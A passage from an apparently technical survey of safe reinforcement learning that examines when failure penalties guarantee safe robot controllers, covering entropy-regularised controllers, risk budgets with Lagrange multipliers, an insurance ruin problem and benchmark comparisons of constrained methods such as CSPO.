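Thomas and colleagues base an algorithm on the bound. It learns a model of the system, simulates 10 steps ahead, and recalculates C after every run from the lowest and highest rewards observed so far. They tested it on four simulated walking and running robots, after removing the standard survival bonuses so that the task reward wouldn't already encourage safety. Failure meant falling over or, for one robot, touching the ground with its head. The algorithm achieved competitive returns with fewer failures than the methods they compared it with.

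Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, use the same bound and horizon assumption but also change the ordinary rewards. They shrink positive rewards for actions with a high estimated risk and negative rewards for actions with a low one. This roughly follows the advice to avoid positive rewards outside the kernel and negative rewards inside it, but it means the controller no longer optimises the original task reward. *ROSARL* (2023) keeps the ordinary rewards unchanged and has the learning program adjust the penalty based on the lowest and highest rewards and values found so far.

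### When failure can take arbitrarily long

All these guarantees depend on a maximum delay before failure. Models with Lipschitz dynamics often have no such maximum, as the example of the pencil balanced on its tip showed. A small extension of that example shows how this affects the penalty.

Suppose a balancing robot's motor can hold it up to some maximum lean, and let y be how far it leans past that limit. Once y is positive, the robot can't recover. Even at full motor power, y grows in proportion to exp(t), with t in seconds, until the robot falls at y = 1. The reward is y per second past the limit and 0 otherwise. A robot that starts at the limit can stay there and earn 0, or lean past it by a small amount ε and fall ln(1/ε) seconds later.

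With τ = 1 second, the growth of the reward cancels the discounting exactly, so each second is worth ε. The risk is also ε, and the penalised objective, ignoring the brief push itself, is

ε·ln(1/ε) − p·ε

The robot's gain is positive whenever ln(1/ε) exceeds p, so a small enough ε makes failure worthwhile however large the penalty. The best choice is ε = exp(−(1 + p)), which delays the fall by 1 + p seconds. A penalty of p = 10 makes the gain tiny, but the robot still oversteps its limit by about 0.000017 and falls 11 seconds later.

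A more patient robot can be safe even though the delay still has no maximum. With τ = 2 seconds, the objective is 2·(√ε − ε) − p·√ε, which is negative for every ε if p is at least 2. But the zeroth-order condition fails, because unviable states close to the limit are worth almost 0 and viable states are worth exactly 0. Massiani and colleagues say that their condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they leave conditions for continuous value functions as an open problem.

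Real walkers fall and real honeybees land in finite time, so Massiani and colleagues suggest adapting Lipschitz models, for example by adding sudden changes to the dynamics, so that the time to failure has an upper limit. The satellite's original equations also violate the assumption, but its grid satisfies it because the grid has finitely many states.

The suggestion is reasonable for the balancing robot, because no real motor can overstep a limit by exactly 0.000017. But the maximum delay then depends on the finest movement that the machine, or the model, allows. If the smallest possible overstep is 0.001, the longest delay is 6.9 seconds and exp(T_f/τ) is 1,000 at τ = 1 second. If the smallest overstep is 0.00001, the factor is 100,000. A finer grid can therefore raise p* without any change in the machine. The formula also overstates the penalty needed in this example. For a smallest overstep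 of 0.001 it gives 999, when 7 is enough, because it assumes that the robot earns the maximum reward throughout the fall.

The penalty can also grow with time. In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) give a reward of up to 1 for each safe step and a penalty of 1/(γ^t·(1 − γ)) for failing at step t. Discounting cancels the growth, so the penalty for any failure, discounted to the start of the run, is 1/(1 − γ), which is more than the rewards before it can total. States where failure is unavoidable have negative values and viable states have positive ones, so the cutoff is 0, with no need to know T_f.

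These penalties quickly become very large. At γ = 0.99, a failure at step 1,000 carries a penalty of about 2.3 million. The values on either side of the cutoff can also be very close to 0, so Sue and colleagues recommend raising the cutoff when the values are learned. In a simulated car task, they used a cutoff of 67.38. To keep the penalties finite, they end every training run after a maximum number of steps. A failure that would come after the last step brings no penalty, so the length of the run replaces T_f.

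## Cases in which no finite penalty removes all risk

In a system without randomness, a penalty only has to outweigh the gain from failing, after allowing for the delay before failure. In a random system the probability of failure matters too, because an action can raise the return every time and lead to failure only occasionally.

### Finite random systems

A finite threshold still exists if there are finitely many states and actions and some controller has zero risk from every viable state. There are then only finitely many deterministic controllers, which always take the same action in the same state. For example, the shelf robot has three actions in each of four cells, which gives 3⁴ = 81 deterministic controllers (actions in the air aren't counted because they have no effect).

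Each deterministic controller has one risk for each starting state. A finite list of numbers has a smallest positive entry, ρ_min, so an unsafe controller has a risk of at least ρ_min from some viable state. If all rewards, including the 0 after failure, lie between r_min and r_max, an unsafe controller's return can exceed that of the best safe controller by at most (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ). Any penalty above

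(r_max − r_min) / ((1 − γ)·ρ_min)

therefore makes every unsafe deterministic controller worse than the best safe one.

A penalty that makes every optimal deterministic controller safe also makes every optimal controller that chooses actions at random safe. Return minus a multiple of risk is a weighted sum of two objectives, and *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) proves that some deterministic controller is optimal for any such sum. A random controller can match it only by mixing actions that are all optimal. If one of those mixtures could lead to failure, a deterministic controller that followed the same path would be optimal and unsafe, which contradicts the assumption about the penalty.

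The threshold can be very large. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut once, adding 1 to its return but with a one-in-a-million chance of causing failure on the next step. The shortcut's discounted risk is γ/1,000,000, so the penalty has to exceed 1,000,000/γ, or about 1.01 million at γ = 0.99. If the shortcut always caused failure, a penalty of just over 1.01 would be enough. The threshold is the same if the shortcut is available at every step, because the return and the risk grow in the same proportion.

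For tasks without discounting, *ROSARL* gives a similar bound, equal to the range of the rewards times D/C. D is the longest average time any controller takes to finish a run. C is the smallest difference between any two controllers in their probability of finishing safely, with each pair compared from the starting state where they differ most. In the shortcut example, D is 1 and C is one in a million, so the bound is again a million.

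The bound also applies to systems in which every controller has some risk. A large enough penalty then selects a controller with the lowest achievable probability of failure, but that probability isn't zero. The bound isn't useful when C is 0, which happens if two different controllers are equally safe from every state.

The paper's learning algorithm leaves out C because calculating it would require the failure probabilities of all controllers. Instead, the penalty starts small and grows slowly as failures occur. With the shortcut, the program would fail about once in every million attempts, so it could take the shortcut for a very long time before the penalty became large enough.

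### No smallest positive risk

With infinitely many actions, there may be no smallest positive risk. Suppose a robot can choose an action of any size a from 0 to 1, which adds a to the return and a² to the discounted risk. For example, a could be its speed on a slippery stretch beside a drop. The robot maximises

a − p·a²

For p up to 1/2, the best choice is a = 1. For larger p, the best choice is a = 1/(2p), where the slope 1 − 2pa is zero.

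| Penalty p | Best action a | Discounted risk | Return minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| 500 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.0005 |

The robot could choose a = 0, which has zero risk, but no finite penalty makes this the best choice. The extra return per unit of risk is 1/a, which grows without limit as a approaches 0. The upper envelope therefore keeps falling towards 0 as the penalty increases and never becomes flat.

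The arithmetic is the same as for the robot arm with a squared penalty, but here the square comes from the system rather than the designer's choice of penalty. Penalising the square root of the risk would work in theory, because a − p·a is negative for every positive a when p exceeds 1. But the square root of an expected value isn't a sum of per-step costs, so the usual one-step relation doesn't apply.

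Limiting the precision of the actions restores a threshold. If the robot's speed has to be a multiple of 0.01, any penalty above 100 makes it choose 0. With multiples of 0.001, the penalty has to exceed 1,000.

A designer who rejects any risk of failure, however small the risk and however large the gain, ranks safety strictly above return. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) formalises this preference with an axiom called "Safety First". Under this axiom, any gamble with a positive chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every gamble with no such chance.

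Under Safety First, the designer compares options by safety and uses the return only to break ties. No single number can represent this preference over all gambles. Standard utility theory assumes continuity, which means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Let C be a crash, and let A and B be safe outcomes, with a higher return for A. Any mixture with some chance of a crash is worse than B, and A alone is better than B, so no mixture is exactly as good as B. Hausner proved in 1954 that if only the continuity assumption is dropped, a list of numbers compared in order can still represent the preference. Safety First needs two numbers, one for safety and one for the return.

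In the example with risk a², this ordering selects a = 0. In a finite system with a zero-risk controller, a large enough penalty selects the same controllers as the strict ordering, because the positive risks have a smallest value.

Putting safety strictly first can also make a robot useless. If the jolts are normally distributed, for example, moving further from the drop always lowers the risk a little, so the robot keeps moving away instead of doing its task.

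### Rewarding random actions

Some learning algorithms, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), add a reward for choosing actions at random, mainly to encourage exploration. The added reward is the entropy of the controller's choice,

H = −Σ π(a|x)·ln π(a|x)

where π(a|x) is the probability of action a in state x. The entropy is 0 if the controller always takes the same action, and ln 4, or about 1.39, if it chooses equally among four. A weight α, called the temperature, sets how much entropy counts. With a failure penalty, the controller maximises

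G + α·S − p·ρ

where S is the expected discounted sum of the entropies and G is now the expected return.

In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani and colleagues show that discounted risk is no longer an exact penalty for this objective. The optimal controller has the softmax form:

π(a|x) = exp(q(x, a)/α) / Σ exp(q(x, b)/α)

The sum runs over all actions b, and q(x, a) is the best total the controller can expect after taking action a, including later entropy and penalties. A finite penalty keeps q finite, and the exponential of a finite number is always positive. The shelf robot therefore has a positive probability of driving off the ledge under any finite penalty.

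This happens because entropy rises steeply near zero probability. Giving an unused action a small probability ε adds roughly ε·ln(1/ε) to the entropy, but the expected penalty grows only in proportion to ε. For small enough ε, the gain in entropy exceeds the expected penalty. The same trade-off applied to the balancing robot that slightly overstepped its limit.

Suppose a state has one safe action and one unsafe action, and the safe action's q is higher by 10. At α = 1, the controller takes the unsafe action with probability 1/(1 + exp(10)), or about 0.000045. At α = 4, the probability is 0.076. If the controller faces this choice at every step, then even at α = 1 the system would fail after about 22,000 steps on average, which is less than two minutes for the flight controller that updates 200 times a second.

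### Making unsafe actions rare

Although the probability of an unsafe action can't be zero, a finite penalty can make it as small as the designer wants. Massiani and colleagues call a controller δ-safe if, in every viable state, each action that leaves the viability kernel has a probability of at most δ. They prove in Theorem 2 that, for any temperature α above 0 and any positive δ and ε, the optimal controller is δ-safe when the penalty is above some finite value. Its probabilities for the actions that stay in the kernel are then also within ε of those of the best controller that never takes unsafe actions.

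The penalty in the proof contains a term proportional to α·ln(1/δ), so each tenfold reduction in δ increases the penalty by 2.3α divided by the smallest discounted risk that can follow an unsafe action. For the shelf robot, that risk is 0.729, so each reduction adds about 3.2α.

Corollary 2 shows that risk can be brought back to zero by replacing a controller with its mode, a second controller that takes the first one's most likely action in each state. The mode is safe if δ is small enough. With four actions, for example, the most likely one has a probability of at least 1/4, so it can't be unsafe if δ is below 1/4. A designer can therefore train a randomized controller and then deploy its mode. Both results assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that the only randomness comes from the controller's choices.

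### The cliff experiment

Massiani and colleagues first tested this on a grid with a cliff, adapted from Sutton and Barto's textbook. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, can move in four directions, and has to reach the right-hand column. Three cells in the middle of the bottom row form the cliff. Each action outside the cliff and the target column earns −1.

In one version, a fence removes the actions that lead into the cliff. A cell beside the cliff then has only three actions, which limits its entropy to ln 3, or about 1.10. Cells that lead there also become less valuable, because they offer less future entropy. As the temperature rises, the most likely path moves away from the cliff and becomes longer. With entropy as the only reward, the controller tends towards the top corners.

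The other version has no fence, but entering the cliff incurs a penalty p and traps the agent there. High enough penalties reproduce the behaviour of the fenced version. If the penalty stays fixed while the temperature α rises, the controller eventually becomes unsafe, partly because the trapped agent keeps receiving an entropy bonus. All four of its actions have the same effect, so it can choose uniformly among them. With the experiment's γ of 0.95, the discounted bonus totals α ln 4/0.05, or about 27.7α.

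### Pendulum and hopper

They then trained neural networks with SAC on two simulated machines, without added noise. For each temperature, they trained 25 controllers from different random seeds and tested the mode of each on 100 runs, with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε added to every action. A run succeeded if the machine never failed.

The first machine is a pendulum that starts upright and fails at an angle of 90 degrees, with a penalty of 90. Its reward is minus the squared difference between its angle and a target of 40 degrees. The motor is too weak to hold the pendulum at the target, so the reward favours moving towards states from which it can't recover. With angles in radians, as in the simulator, standing upright gives a reward of about −0.49 per step, or a discounted total of −49 at γ = 0.99. The penalty of 90 for an early fall is larger than the loss that falling could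 avoid.

The second machine is a one-legged hopper that earns rewards for moving forward and staying upright. The text of the paper gives its failure penalty as 500, although the list of training settings gives 300. The average success rates were:

| Temperature α | Pendulum, no noise | Pendulum, ε = 1 | Pendulum, ε = 2 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, ε = 0.5 | Hopper, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
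| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.48 |

The largest noise is as strong as the machine's strongest action, which is 2 for the pendulum and 1 for the hopper. Higher temperatures generally helped, but not every increase did. At ε = 0.5, for example, the hopper's success rate fell from 67 per cent at α = 0.4 to 54 per cent at α = 0.5. The hopper's results also varied widely between seeds.

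The extra robustness reduced return on both machines. The pendulum settled closer to upright and further from its target. The hopper moved more slowly, and at high temperatures some controllers kept it standing still, which earned the reward for staying upright. Those controllers count as successes in the table even though they don't do the task.

The theorems don't predict the success rates under noise, and Corollary 2 doesn't apply when an outside disturbance changes the mode's actions. Massiani and colleagues do prove that, when unsafe actions are unavailable, a higher temperature never lowers the optimal controller's total entropy. They explain the robustness by arguing that a controller with high entropy stays where many actions are safe, so a random disturbance is less likely to be fatal. They support this explanation with experiments and leave a proof to future work.

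The hopper's failures without noise are a separate problem. In a finite system, a large enough penalty would make the mode of an exactly optimal controller safe. But the hopper has continuous states and actions, and its training only approximates the optimum. Massiani and colleagues attribute the variation between seeds to poor solutions found during training.

Training ends each run at failure, which makes the required penalty smaller because the controller loses all the entropy it could have received afterwards. This loss, which the agent trapped in the cliff does not have, acts as an additional penalty that grows with the temperature.

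### Neural-network controllers

*Safe Value Functions* leaves open whether a finite penalty guarantees safety when a neural network represents the controller. In their proof, Massiani and colleagues switch an unsafe controller to safe actions just before the system leaves the kernel. A neural network may be unable to make this switch, because the same weights affect its actions in many states.

Suppose a robot has to keep moving on a shelf with a ledge at each end. It can stay on the shelf by turning round at each ledge. But if the controller has only one setting, which fixes the same direction for every cell, the robot always falls. A larger penalty can change which ledge it falls from, but can't prevent the fall.

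Even a network that can represent the right preferences may have positive risk. Many networks produce their action probabilities with a softmax, so no action has a probability of exactly zero, even without a reward for entropy. Training with a sufficient penalty can keep lowering the probability of an unsafe action, but that probability never reaches zero with finite weights. Deploying a controller that always takes the most likely action solves this problem, provided that action is safe in every viable state.

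If the network estimates the values of actions, its errors can also lead to the wrong choice. For the hurried shelf robot at the ledge, a penalty of 10 makes driving off worth 5.58 less than moving towards the dock. The robot is sure to choose the dock only if the error in each estimate is below 2.79, half the difference. A penalty of 100 raises this limit to 35.6. The larger penalty therefore helps only if the network's errors grow more slowly than the limit, which is not guaranteed in general.

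Later work on penalties for learned controllers proves weaker properties than zero risk. *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (2024) uses a second network to adjust the penalty to the size of the violation, and proves that constraint satisfaction improves consistently and that the worst violation is bounded. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) analyses a method that uses a squared penalty on violations, and squared penalties typically aren't exact.

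*CSPO* combines a squared penalty with a second weight that rises while the controller exceeds its cost limit. Its convergence result allows a small remaining violation of that limit. The analysis also assumes that some controller's cost is strictly below the limit. No controller can do this when the limit is zero, because discounted risk can't be negative.

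## Return under a limit on risk

Where some risk is unavoidable or worth taking, the designer can set a risk budget η above zero and look for the best controller that stays within it:

maximise G(x, u) subject to ρ(x, u) ≤ η

Both G and ρ are averages over random runs. A problem of this form is a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard model in reinforcement learning, with rewards and random transitions that depend only on the current state and action. The constraint limits a second discounted sum, here of failure signals.

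The designer also has to decide which starting states the limit covers. Massiani and colleagues apply it to every viable state, and Geibel and Wysotzki to each state in a set the designer chooses. *CSPO* limits the average over random starting states, so with η = 0.01, a robot could crash immediately from one starting position in every hundred and still meet the limit.

### What a budget promises

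The earlier bound on failing by a deadline applies to any controller within the budget:

P(T ≤ H) ≤ η/γ^H

With η = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the chance of failing within 100 steps is at most 2.7 per cent. The bound reaches 100 per cent at about step 458. A controller that is certain to fail after that, like the one that always fails at step 500, can still meet the limit on risk.

To guarantee a chance of at most δ within H steps, the designer can set η = δ·γ^H. For δ = 1 per cent, this gives:

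| Horizon H (steps) | Budget η, γ = 0.99 | Budget η, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0037 | 0.0090 |
| 500 | 0.000066 | 0.0061 |
| 1,000 | 0.00000043 | 0.0037 |

At γ = 0.99, the limit on discounted risk for 1,000 steps is so small that it rules out even a one-in-a-million chance of failing on the first step. Raising γ is the better way to cover a long horizon.

Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, prove a similar guarantee. If the expected discounted number of unsafe steps is at most δ·γ^H, the chance of leaving the safe set by step H is at most δ. Their measure counts every unsafe step, not only the first. For a robot that stays on the floor after falling, it equals ρ/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.99 their condition is 100 times as strict as it needs to be. For a robot that leaves the safe set for only one step,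 it equals ρ.

Some researchers use a sum over steps because standard reinforcement learning methods can optimise such sums, but they see no straightforward way to optimise the probability of staying safe throughout a run. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later proposed an algorithm for limiting that probability directly.

### The multiplier as a price

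The usual way to handle the limit is to move it into the objective:

G − λ·(ρ − η)

The number λ is a non-negative Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed λ, the term λη doesn't depend on the controller, so maximising this expression is the same as maximising return with a penalty of p = λ. But the designer now chooses η and has to find the corresponding λ.

For any λ, the maximum of this expression over all controllers is at least the best return within the budget, because the extra term never lowers the score of a controller with ρ ≤ η. The lowest of these upper bounds is the dual value, and the duality gap is the dual value minus the best return within the budget. Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero if rewards are bounded, controllers may choose actions at random, and some controller has a risk strictly below the budget.

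The hurried shelf robot with the chute illustrates this. From the ledge, driving off has a return of −1 and a risk of 0.729, taking the chute has a return of −1.5 and a risk of 0.282, and driving to the dock has a return of −2.71 and a risk of 0. If the risk budget is 0.1, only driving to the dock meets it. But a robot that takes the chute with probability 0.354 and otherwise drives to the dock has a risk of 0.1 and a return of −2.28.

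The matching multiplier is 4.28, the penalty at which the chute and the dock tie. The upper bound there is −2.71 + 4.28 × 0.1 = −2.28, which leaves no gap between the bound and the best return. The multiplier is also the rate at the which the best return rises with the budget, so raising the budget by 0.01 raises the best return by about 0.043. With a budget of 0.5, the robot mixes driving off with the chute, and the multiplier falls to 1.12.

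According to a result by Feinberg and Shwartz that Geibel and Wysotzki cite, when return and risk share a discount factor and the starting state is fixed, some optimal controller chooses at random in at most one state, and only between two actions. For the shelf robot, that state is the ledge.

### A tie at the right penalty

Knowing the right multiplier isn't enough to find the right controller. Massiani and colleagues show this with their example of one viable state and one failure state. The safe action earns 0 and stays in the viable state, while the unsafe action earns 1 and leads to failure on the next step. The discount factor is 0.1 and the budget is 0.01.

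Suppose the controller chooses once, at the start, and takes the unsafe action with probability θ. Its return is θ and its risk is 0.1θ. The best controller within the budget therefore has θ = 0.1 and a return of 0.1. With a penalty p, the objective is

θ − p·0.1θ = θ·(1 − 0.1p)

| Penalty p | Best θ | Discounted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Exactly 10 | any value from 0 to 1 | anywhere from 0 to 0.1 |
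| Above 10 | 0 | 0 |

Only a penalty of 10 makes θ = 0.1 optimal, but at that penalty every other θ is optimal too. A program that solves the penalised problem may output a controller that always fails, with ten times the permitted risk, or one that never fails and has zero return. The objective at p = 10 doesn't contain the risk limit η, so it doesn't favour θ = 0.1 over other values.

The duality gap is still zero, because at λ = 10 the upper bound is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, which equals the best return within the budget. A zero gap ensures that at least one maximiser at the right multiplier solves the constrained problem, but others may break the limit or get too little return. Paternain and colleagues describe maximising the penalised objective at the optimal multiplier as equivalent to solving the constrained problem. In this example, that holds for the optimal value but not for every optimal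 controller.

This calculation assumes the controller chooses only once. If it instead draws again at every step, the budget allows it to take the unsafe action with a probability of only 1/11 (about 0.091). The return is still ten times the risk, so the tie at 10 remains.

Both controllers have a discounted risk of 0.01 and a return of 0.1. On 90 per cent of runs, the controller that draws once never fails, but the one that keeps drawing eventually fails on every run, after 11 steps on average.

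Massiani and colleagues conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks with a nonzero risk budget. Their guarantee for zero risk still holds, because in that case a penalty above the threshold makes every unsafe controller strictly worse.

### Adjusting the multiplier from measured risk

The designer rarely knows the right multiplier in advance, so the program adjusts it during training. After each round, it measures the current controller's risk, for example by averaging γ^T over several runs, and then sets

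new λ = max(0, λ + s·(measured risk − η))

where s is a step size. The penalty rises while the controller is over budget and falls while it is under. Paternain and colleagues use this rule with their own measure of safety, and show that each update is approximately a step of gradient descent on the upper bound.

In the two-action example with s = 10 and λ starting at 0, suppose the program finds the best controller in every round and chooses the safe action in a tie. For the first 12 rounds the controller always takes the unsafe action, and λ rises by 0.9 a round to 10.8. The controller then switches to the safe action, and λ falls by 0.1 a round for nine rounds, to 9.9. One unsafe round then raises λ back to 10.8, and the cycle repeats.

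One in ten of the controllers from a full cycle is unsafe, so a designer who saves them all and picks one at random gets the unsafe action with probability 0.1, even though no single controller takes it with that probability. If the designer keeps only the last controller, it will either earn nothing or always fail.

If no controller can meet the budget, the measured risk exceeds η in every round and the multiplier λ grows without limit. A steadily rising λ may therefore mean that the budget is infeasible, though slow learning can also make λ rise for a while.

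In practice, the program rarely trains the controller to the optimum before changing λ. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes an ideal version, which keeps improving the controller between changes to λ, from a practical version, which updates the controller only once. The practical version needs much less computation per round, but λ and the controller are then each adjusted in response to the other while both are still changing.

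For the version that trains the controller thoroughly, Paternain and colleagues prove that the upper bound converges to a neighbourhood of the best constrained return. They assume that training finds a nearly optimal controller for each λ. A neural network adds an error of at most

(B + Λ)·ε/(1 − γ)

where B is the largest reward, ε measures how closely the network can match any desired action probabilities, and Λ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for a slightly tighter problem. With B = 1, Λ = 10, ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the error is at most 1.1, on a scale where returns can reach 100. This result concerns the value of the bound, so it doesn't guarantee that the last controller meets the budget.

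### A limit on the time of ruin

Ties are not inevitable, as a problem from insurance mathematics shows. Hernández, Junca and Moreno-Franco (2016), in *A time of ruin constrained optimal dividend problem*, consider a company that pays dividends out of its reserves until the reserves fall below zero. The company maximises its expected discounted dividends subject to

E[exp(−qT)] ≤ K

where T is the time of ruin and q is the discount rate for the dividends. This is a budget K on discounted risk in continuous time, with τ = 1/q.

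Under a condition on the distribution of claims, and without transaction costs, the best strategy for any multiplier is a barrier. The company pays out whatever it holds above the barrier and nothing otherwise. Suppose reserves start at 2 million and follow Brownian motion with an average gain of 1 million a year, a variance of 2 per year in squared millions, and q = 0.1. The paper's formulas then give:

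| Barrier (millions) | Expected discounted dividends (millions) | Discounted risk of ruin |
|---|---|---|
| 4.19 | 7.47 | 0.197 |
| 5 | 7.28 | 0.147 |
| 6 | 6.79 | 0.123 |
| 8 | 5.70 | 0.114 |
| No dividends | 0 | 0.113 |

Without a limit on risk, the best barrier is 4.19 million. If the limit K is 0.147, the best barrier is 5 million and the multiplier is about 10, so lowering the limit by 0.01 reduces dividends by roughly 0.1 million. No strategy can meet a limit below 0.113, because the company faces that much risk even if it never pays a dividend.

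Each multiplier has exactly one optimal barrier, because each further reduction in risk gives up more return than the one before. The barrier rises continuously with the multiplier, so the company can reach any feasible limit above 0.113 without choosing at random. In the two-action example, return and risk stay in a fixed proportion, so there is a multiplier at which every mixture is equally good.

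Hernández and colleagues also suggest setting K = exp(−qt), which requires the company's expected discounted lifetime to be at least that of a company certain to survive for t years. With q = 0.1 and t = 20 years, K is 0.135. *Optimality of refraction strategies for a constrained dividend problem* (Junca, Moreno-Franco and colleagues, 2018) extends the approach to companies that pay dividends at a continuous rate instead of in lump sums.

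### Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm

For most machines nobody has such formulas, and the program has to learn both return and risk from experience. Geibel and Wysotzki gave an early full treatment of this problem in 2005. They limit the undiscounted probability of ever reaching an error state and maximise

ξ·V − ρ

where V is the expected return and ξ is a weight. Dividing by ξ shows that this is the same as a penalty of 1/ξ.

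The algorithm is a variant of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state from observed transitions. It keeps one estimate for return and another for risk, and chooses the action with the best weighted combination. It adjusts the weight as follows:

1. Start with ξ = 0, which ignores return, and learn a controller with the lowest risk.
2. If even this controller exceeds the limit, report that the limit is infeasible.
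3. Otherwise raise ξ a little and continue learning from the current estimates.
4. Stop when the risk from some starting state exceeds the limit.

The penalty therefore starts at infinity and decreases. In the algorithms of Paternain and colleagues and in *CSPO*, the multiplier starts at or near zero and rises, so risk has little influence on the early controllers. Starting from the lowest risk is more cautious if the program learns on a real machine, although it still has to learn that first controller by trial and error.

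Geibel and Wysotzki consider only deterministic controllers, because these are efficient and predictable. This restriction can lower the return. In the two-action example, the only deterministic controller within the risk limit never takes the unsafe action, so the algorithm would achieve a return of 0 instead of 0.1.

They first tested the algorithm on their six-by-six grid, with a 13 per cent risk limit. It stopped at ξ = 0.64, a penalty of about 1.56. The risk was within the limit in every ordinary cell, and the controller's routes lay between those of the lowest-risk and highest-return controllers. They obtained the highest-return controller at ξ = 4, a penalty of only 0.25.

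The second test was the feed tank, over 16 time steps, with a limit on the probability that the level would leave its permitted range. They compared their results with those of Li and colleagues, who had solved the same problem by numerical optimisation using a known linear model and normally distributed inflows. The figures are total squared deviations from the ideal outflow, so smaller is better:

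| Method | Limit of 20 per cent | Limit of 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, fixed schedule | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, fixed schedule | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learned, reacts to the tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

The figures for the learned controllers are averages over ten training runs, each with 1,000 test runs. The controller that reacts to the tank level did best by a wide margin, probably in large part because it had that information. Comparing the two fixed schedules is fairer, and the learned one did better than the numerical method's at the looser limit but worse at the tighter one.

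In a harder version, the concentrations of two substances also had to stay within limits. The lowest risk the algorithm could reach was 6.2 per cent, so it could not have met a limit of 5 per cent. The starting controller at ξ = 0 shows this before the search for return begins.

### When return and risk use different discount factors

On the grid, Geibel and Wysotzki discounted the return by 0.9 per step but didn't discount the risk. Using different discount factors for return and risk can make a controller's preferences change over time.

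Suppose a robot can take a gamble that adds 1 to its return and has a 10 per cent chance of causing failure. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a penalty of 9.5 on undiscounted risk, the gamble is worth 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 when the robot reaches it, so the robot takes it. One step earlier, the same gamble is worth 0.9 − 0.95 = −0.05, because discounting shrinks the gain but not the risk, so the best plan from that state is to refuse it. The best plan therefore changes once the robot reaches the gamble.

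In general, no controller whose actions don't depend on time can be optimal from every state under such an objective. The learning algorithm searches for such a controller, so its estimates may oscillate instead of converging. Geibel and Wysotzki conjecture that the algorithm converges, possibly to a suboptimal controller, if the system can never return to an earlier state.

They fix this by discounting the risk by the same factor as the return. The gamble is then worth 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 one step earlier, so the two views agree. Return and risk now combine into an ordinary discounted sum of rewards, so the algorithm converges to an optimal controller for a fixed ξ and finitely many states.

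Discounted risk is never higher than the actual probability of failure, so using it for the limit as well would be too lenient. The suggested algorithm therefore keeps two risk estimates, using discounted risk to choose actions and the undiscounted probability to decide when to stop raising ξ.

On the grid, this version produced the same controller as the original. The original had settled despite the mismatch because its learning steps shrank towards zero. Oscillations did occur in preliminary experiments, though mostly between sensible controllers. The tank test couldn't reveal the problem because neither return nor risk was discounted.

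### Neural-network methods

Deep reinforcement learning has its own form of oscillation even when the discount factors match. According to *CSPO*, the multiplier reacts to violations only after they happen. The controller is unsafe while the multiplier is small, and by the time the controller recovers, the multiplier is often so large that the controller becomes too cautious.

*CSPO* adds an immediate correction to the network's weights whenever the measured cost exceeds the limit. If the cost is over the limit by g, and a small change in the weights can lower it at a rate of m per unit of change, the smallest change that brings the cost back to the limit is about g/m. Each correction is meant to remove only a fraction α of the excess. With a cost of 30, a limit of 25 and α = 0.3, the target is 28.5.

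The correction disappears once the cost is within the limit, so it doesn't change which controllers solve the constrained problem. When the cost is very sensitive to the weights, the method takes smaller steps to avoid overshooting. In three walking and running tasks, the method took an average of 2.3 to 4.2 training rounds to bring the cost back to the limit when sensitivity was low, and 5.3 to 7.5 when it was high.

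The paper compares the method with 11 others on nine simulated tasks. In the five locomotion tasks, the robot incurs a cost for moving too fast, and in the four navigation tasks for entering unsafe regions. The limit on the average total cost per run is 25. PPO-Lag uses the plain multiplier update, and C-TRPO, from 2025, restricts each update to controllers that it estimates to be safe. The table gives the return at the end of training, with the cost in brackets:

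| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lag | C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,232 (24.5) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,043 (18.0) |
| Humanoid | 6,497 (18.0) | 6,415 (25.5) | 5,451 (15.9) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,008 (15.5) | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,749 (15.3) |
| Hopper | 1,692 (7.1) | 607 (22.6) | 1,597 (23.2) |
| Swimmer | 91 (4.8) | 64 (30.5) | 68 (16.5) |
| CarButton | 0.70 (23.4) | 0.52 (25.8) | 0.65 (34.8) |
| CarGoal | 27.1 (24.0) | 27.7 (26.8) | 23.1 (28.3) |
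| PointButton | 10.2 (24.4) | 9.1 (24.1) | 6.5 (28.9) |
| PointGoal | 23.8 (23.7) | 21.8 (22.0) | 19.3 (24.8) |

CSPO's average cost stayed within the limit on all nine tasks, while PPO-Lag exceeded it on four and C-TRPO on three. Some exceeded it only slightly, such as PPO-Lag on Humanoid, with an average cost of 25.5. But on HalfCheetah, C-TRPO's return was 37 per cent higher than CSPO's at almost the same cost, and another method, FOCOPS, had a return of 2,871 at a cost of 20.3. The results come from only five training runs per method, and some vary widely, such as CSPO's 91 ± 56 on Swimmer. CSPO also used a different α for each of the two groups of tasks.

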